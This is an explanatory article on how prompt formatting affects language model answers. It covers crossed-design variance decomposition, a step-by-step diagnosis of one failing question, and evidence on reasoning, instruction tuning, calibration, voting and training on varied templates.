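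Varying both the format and the way answers are measured can also show more than varying either alone. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether models understand emphasis. "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" means that she did nothing else, while "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY" means that she swam on no other day. Token probabilities reflected such differences better than chance in every model, but direct questions worked far better in some larger models. Pasternak then replaced familiar markers of emphasis, such as bold and italics, with random ones. Accuracy fell more when measured by token probabilities than by questions, so a study that used only probabilities would have overestimated how much the unfamiliar markers hurt. Unlike separators, these markers carry meaning, but the same design would work for separators.

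A study should test changes of layout and changes of meaning together, because a model that recalls stock answers can still be right when the layout changes but wrong when the meaning does. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) made both kinds of change to the same 100 school mathematics problems. Some versions had a new layout but the same words and numbers, and others had no possible answer. The stronger models coped well with the new layouts, but all four models did poorly when a problem rested on an impossible premise. They tended to calculate an answer anyway, which looks like a shortcut. However, they reliably noticed when a problem left out essential information, so they could detect some changes of meaning.

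### The same questions in many formats

Before testing causes, an evaluator needs to know how much of the variation in answers comes from format. The clearest way to measure this is a crossed experiment, in which the model answers every question in every format several times. With 500 questions, ten formats and 20 runs of each combination, this takes 100,000 replies.

Let $Y_{qfr}$ be 1 if the model answers question $q$ correctly in format $f$ on run $r$, and 0 otherwise. Then

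$$Y_{qfr} = \mu + a_q + b_f + c_{qf} + e_{qfr},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall accuracy, $a_q$ is how much easier or harder the question is than average, and $b_f$ is how much the format helps or hurts on average. The term $c_{qf}$ is any further effect of this format on this question, and $e_{qfr}$ is the variation between runs. If these terms are independent, their variances add up to the total:

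$$\text{Var}(Y) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2.$$

Suppose four questions in two formats have these true chances of a right answer:

| Question | With a colon | With a dash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Both formats average 50%, so the format part is zero. The four questions average 100%, 50%, 50% and 0%, and the variance of these averages is 0.125. If question and format had only separate effects, questions 2 and 3 would score 50% in both formats. Their actual scores are all 40 points away from that, and averaging the squared differences over all eight cells gives a question-by-format part of 0.08. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$ between runs, which averages 0.045 over the eight cells.

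The total variance is 0.25, of which 50% comes from differences between questions, 32% from format affecting some questions differently from others, and 18% from sampling. Comparing the two averages would have shown no difference. Running each prompt only once, as in the study by Romanou and colleagues, would have mixed the format and sampling parts together. In a real experiment the chances have to be estimated, and an average of $R$ runs still contains noise with variance $\sigma_e^2/R$. A mixed model, the standard statistical tool for crossed designs, removes this noise from the other parts.

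In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) fitted a fuller model of this kind, adding terms for the language model and the sampling temperature. On MMLU, the terms involving the prompt accounted for 2.7%, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many replies. If Messing had counted the cut-off replies as wrong, the prompt's share would have been 70%. All the formats in a crossed experiment therefore have to ask for the same kind of answer and use the same scoring.

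The 2.7% also answers a different question from the 32% in the example. It is a share of the uncertainty in the average score, which for $Q$ questions, $F$ formats and $R$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{QF} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{QFR}.$$

The question-by-format part shrinks quickly here because the effects cancel over many questions. With 200 questions, four formats and eight runs, the 32% in the example would become about 14%. Format can have large effects on individual questions even when this part is a small share of the uncertainty in a benchmark score.

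The sampling part also has to be defined carefully. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), an analysis of how much reasoning results vary, repeat effects explain only about 1% of the variance, and about a quarter remains unexplained. But these repeat effects seem to measure whether one whole run went better than another. If one question changes from wrong to right and another from right to wrong in the same run, the changes would cancel out and end up in the unexplained quarter.

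None of the four parts is enough to identify a cause. A large format part means that some formats do worse on most questions, which could happen because replies are unreadable or the task is unclear. Sadrieh found this pattern on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sentence endings, where a few templates did badly throughout and only 15% of the variability depended on the pairing of template and question. A large question-by-format part could come from any of the explanations, but the evaluator can use it to find which questions to examine.

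### One failing question

Suppose the experiment picks out the toy question about whether "lazy" or "dog" comes first. The correct option is always listed first. The software has recorded a right answer in 19 of 20 runs with lettered options, but in only 3 of 20 with Roman numerals. An evaluator could proceed like this:

1. Run both versions again, so that bad luck in the first runs doesn't exaggerate the gap. This time the scores are 18 and 4.
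2. Have a judge read the 16 failures with numerals. Two of them say "lazy" in words, which the software had rejected. That makes 6 right answers, and the other 14 replies choose II.
3. State the task more fully, without saying how to reply. The score stays at 6, so an unclear task is now unlikely.
4. Keep the numerals in the list but ask for the word itself. The model writes "lazy" 19 times, so it can pick the right word in this layout. It might still be picking the adjective.
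5. Change the text to "the dog is lazy" and ask for the word again. The model now writes "dog" 18 times, which rules out the adjective rule.
6. Go back to the original text, ask for a numeral again, and swap the options so that "lazy" is II. The model answers II 19 times. It seems to prefer that label whether or not it is right.
7. Copy the activations at the end of each option from the lettered run, then separately those at the last position before the reply. Only the second patch corrects the answer, which suggests that the trouble arises after the model has chosen an option.
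8. Train a copy of the model on ordinary text full of Roman numerals. If the preference for II fades, unfamiliar numerals were part of its cause.

The result is a performance failure, perhaps caused by an unfamiliar format. The order of the steps matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, asking for the word would be uninformative if the software couldn't read the reply. The list leaves out asking the model to reason more because a success would be consistent with nearly every explanation. The diagnosis covers only this question, and another question that fails with the same numerals might recover at step 3.

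### What a cure can show

No published study has put the same questions through all these tests. Researchers have more often tried to make models steadier and then reasoned backwards from what worked. The difficulty is that a cure can close the gap between two formats in at least three ways. Training, for example, might lead to any of these results:

| | Working format | Failing format |
|---|---|---|
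| Before training | 80% | 50% |
| Training taught a missing ability | 90% | 90% |
| Training exposed an ability already present | 80% | 80% |
| Training only made the answers agree | 65% | 65% |

The spread falls to zero in every case, so it can't distinguish between them. Accuracy in the working format helps distinguish them, but the second and third rows can still be hard to tell apart, because training could teach the model a separate method that works only in the failing format. If the practice questions were on unrelated subjects and the model improved quickly, it more likely had the ability already.

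### Longer reasoning

The best evidence on reasoning comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments with meaningless text. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low on MMLU-Pro sharply reduced the instability, and raised accuracy on questions without the added text from 81.2% to 87.9%. Raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce the losses on the worst tenth of questions for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

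GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, so it was prompted to work step by step. The table shows the change on two benchmarks, in points above the noise floor.

| | Instability, direct answer | Instability, step by step | Worst-tenth loss, direct answer | Worst-tenth loss, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

The smaller gain on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, makes sense if reasoning mainly fixes calculation mistakes. GPT-5.4's errors also fit this explanation. At high effort, its calculation mistakes largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

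This supports the idea that a model forced to answer immediately can't do enough computation, but it doesn't show that the model already had the right answer and failed to express it. Someone who can multiply two large numbers on paper but not in their head doesn't know the product until they work it out. Reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which the model is about equally likely to give either of two answers, so it could reduce flips without changing the effect of the added text.

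Step-by-step reasoning may help less with other disturbances. When Romanou and colleagues gave prompts with typos, missing words or extra spaces to Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning reduced the average loss in accuracy only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Average loss is a different measure from instability, and reasoning can't always recover a missing word.

### Larger models, instruction tuning and solved examples

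Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models on ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differed in details such as casing and separators. Instead of counting flips, they measured how combinations of words contribute to an answer. Let $v(S)$ be the log odds of the right answer when the model sees only the words in $S$ and a mask hides the rest of the question and options. The interaction between two words $a$ and $b$ is

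$$I_{ab} = v(a, b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is what the two words add together beyond what each adds alone. Larger sets of words follow the same pattern, with more terms.

One question was which animal does not lay eggs. When "Answers" in the template was changed to "ANSWERS", the model's answer went from right to wrong. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

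The sensitivity score divides the change in each interaction between two templates by that interaction's average size in the two. It would be 0 if nothing changed and 2 if every interaction reversed its sign. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions changed sign or at least doubled or halved.

Within a model family, larger models had lower sensitivity scores. Instruction-tuned models nearly always scored lower than their base versions, and dense models lower than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Adding solved examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and the first example usually reduced it most.

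The underspecification explanation predicts the effect of the first example. But an example also shows the layout and the form of the reply, so it could be making the format more familiar or removing an obstacle to answering. Instruction tuning combines the same three changes, and model size may affect all of them. A control with examples of a different task in the same layout would help separate these effects.

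Qin and colleagues report that the improvements came mostly from interactions between few words, while interactions between many words stayed unstable. Part of this difference may arise because larger interactions combine more model outputs (four for two words, 1,024 for ten), so small unrelated changes in the outputs can add up. Most of the outputs for a ten-word interaction also come from questions with many words masked, which are very unlike the questions people normally ask.

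The finding about instruction tuning conflicts with results from Zhang and colleagues. With irrelevant text in the prompt, the instability of Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU rose from 3.7 points in the base model to 6.3 after further training, and that of Gemma 4 12B rose from 6.7 to 8.4. The developers of Olmo 3 released versions from each stage of training, and its instability rose both when it learned from example responses and when it learned from human-style preferences between responses.

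Both findings could be right. One study changed the template, while the other added text. They also used different measures. Qin and colleagues divide each change by the size of the effect, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure the change in the probability of a right answer. If further training makes a model more confident, its probabilities can change more even when its interactions are steadier in relative terms. The claim that instruction tuning reduces sensitivity is therefore too general to support any one explanation.

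### Calibration, voting and training on varied formats

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested several remedies under the same conditions, using 52 tasks, ten formats and eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. It compared each remedy with an ordinary prompt containing two solved examples.

| Remedy | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Effect on accuracy |
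|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher |
| Averaging probabilities over formats | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Training on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

Batch calibration takes its estimate of the model's label preferences from a batch of $B$ questions:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[ \log p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x_i) \right].$$

Calibration provides more evidence about causes than the other two remedies. It doesn't change the model or use any correct answers, so it can't have taught the model to do the tasks. Its success, like Zhao and colleagues' results for GPT-3, suggests that some formats shift a model's preference between labels. However, the method in effect assumes that the labels are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label correct for 90% of the questions, calibration's performance fell more than that of the other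 methods.

The training result is some evidence against the unfamiliar-format explanation, which predicts that practice with many formats should reduce the spread between them. Accuracy rose a lot, so the models learned something, but seven of the eight were no more consistent across formats. However, the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and heavier training might have reduced the spread.

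In the same study, the standard deviation of Gemma-2-9B's scores across formats was about 16 points when the software required an exact match with the written reply, and 1.5 when it ranked the options by probability. Hua and colleagues found the reverse for this model, with unstable probabilities and stable written replies. They used a flexible judge, and their prompts shared no solved examples with this study's, so the two results suggest that neither way of getting an answer is inherently stable.

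Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. In these tests, they posed each question in several formats and took the model's most common answer (a majority vote).

| Model | Accuracy | Spread | Accuracy with voting | Spread with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 | 62.5% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 | 74.2% | 2.8 |

The two larger models were much steadier than Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose spreads on the same tasks averaged 16.1 and 19.0 points. The larger models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

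Voting across formats reduces the spread whatever its cause. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of formats, and the formats err independently, a majority vote over five of them is right 68% of the time. If it answers correctly in only 40% of formats, the vote is right 32% of the time. Voting makes the answers to both questions more consistent, but gains on questions like the first can be offset by losses on questions like the second, which would explain why accuracy hardly changed. Voting is useful to someone who needs consistent answers, but it mostly hides the model's sensitivity to format without fixing the cause.

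Sadrieh tried changing the training, using 48 datasets with several templates each to train four base models, and then tested the models on 11 new datasets. The templates varied in wording as well as layout. Simply mixing the templates gave the highest accuracy on three of the models but did little to improve consistency on individual questions.

One possible reason is that templates pull the model in different directions during training. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters. This is less conflict than chance would produce, since five templates pushing at random would conflict on about 94%. Sadrieh's remedy drops the smallest adjustments, finds the direction with the largest total adjustment for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction.

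This roughly halved the variance between templates on individual questions for the two small models, which have 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. It had no such advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with the lighter method that adjusts only added parameters. The result on the small models suggests that conflicting adjustments contribute to sensitivity, at least in training of this kind. It doesn't show whether the models gained an ability or only learned to give the same answer across templates.

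In a closer look at six unstable questions, the 1-billion-parameter model gave the same answer under every template on four of them after the remedy, but on one of those four the answer was always wrong. The main measure can't detect this problem because it leaves out questions that a model gets wrong under every template. A question that goes from sometimes right to never right therefore drops out of the results, which makes the model look more consistent.

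Another experiment in the thesis directly tests a possible cause of better performance. Across training methods, accuracy tended to be higher when a model's internal states for different wordings of the same question were more alike, compared with its states for other questions. Sadrieh therefore trained the two small models to increase this similarity at the end of the prompt. It rose from 0.21 in one model and 0.08 in the other to 0.61 in both, but the answers became no more consistent, and one model's accuracy fell by 4.4 points. The similarity was therefore correlated with better performance but did not cause it.
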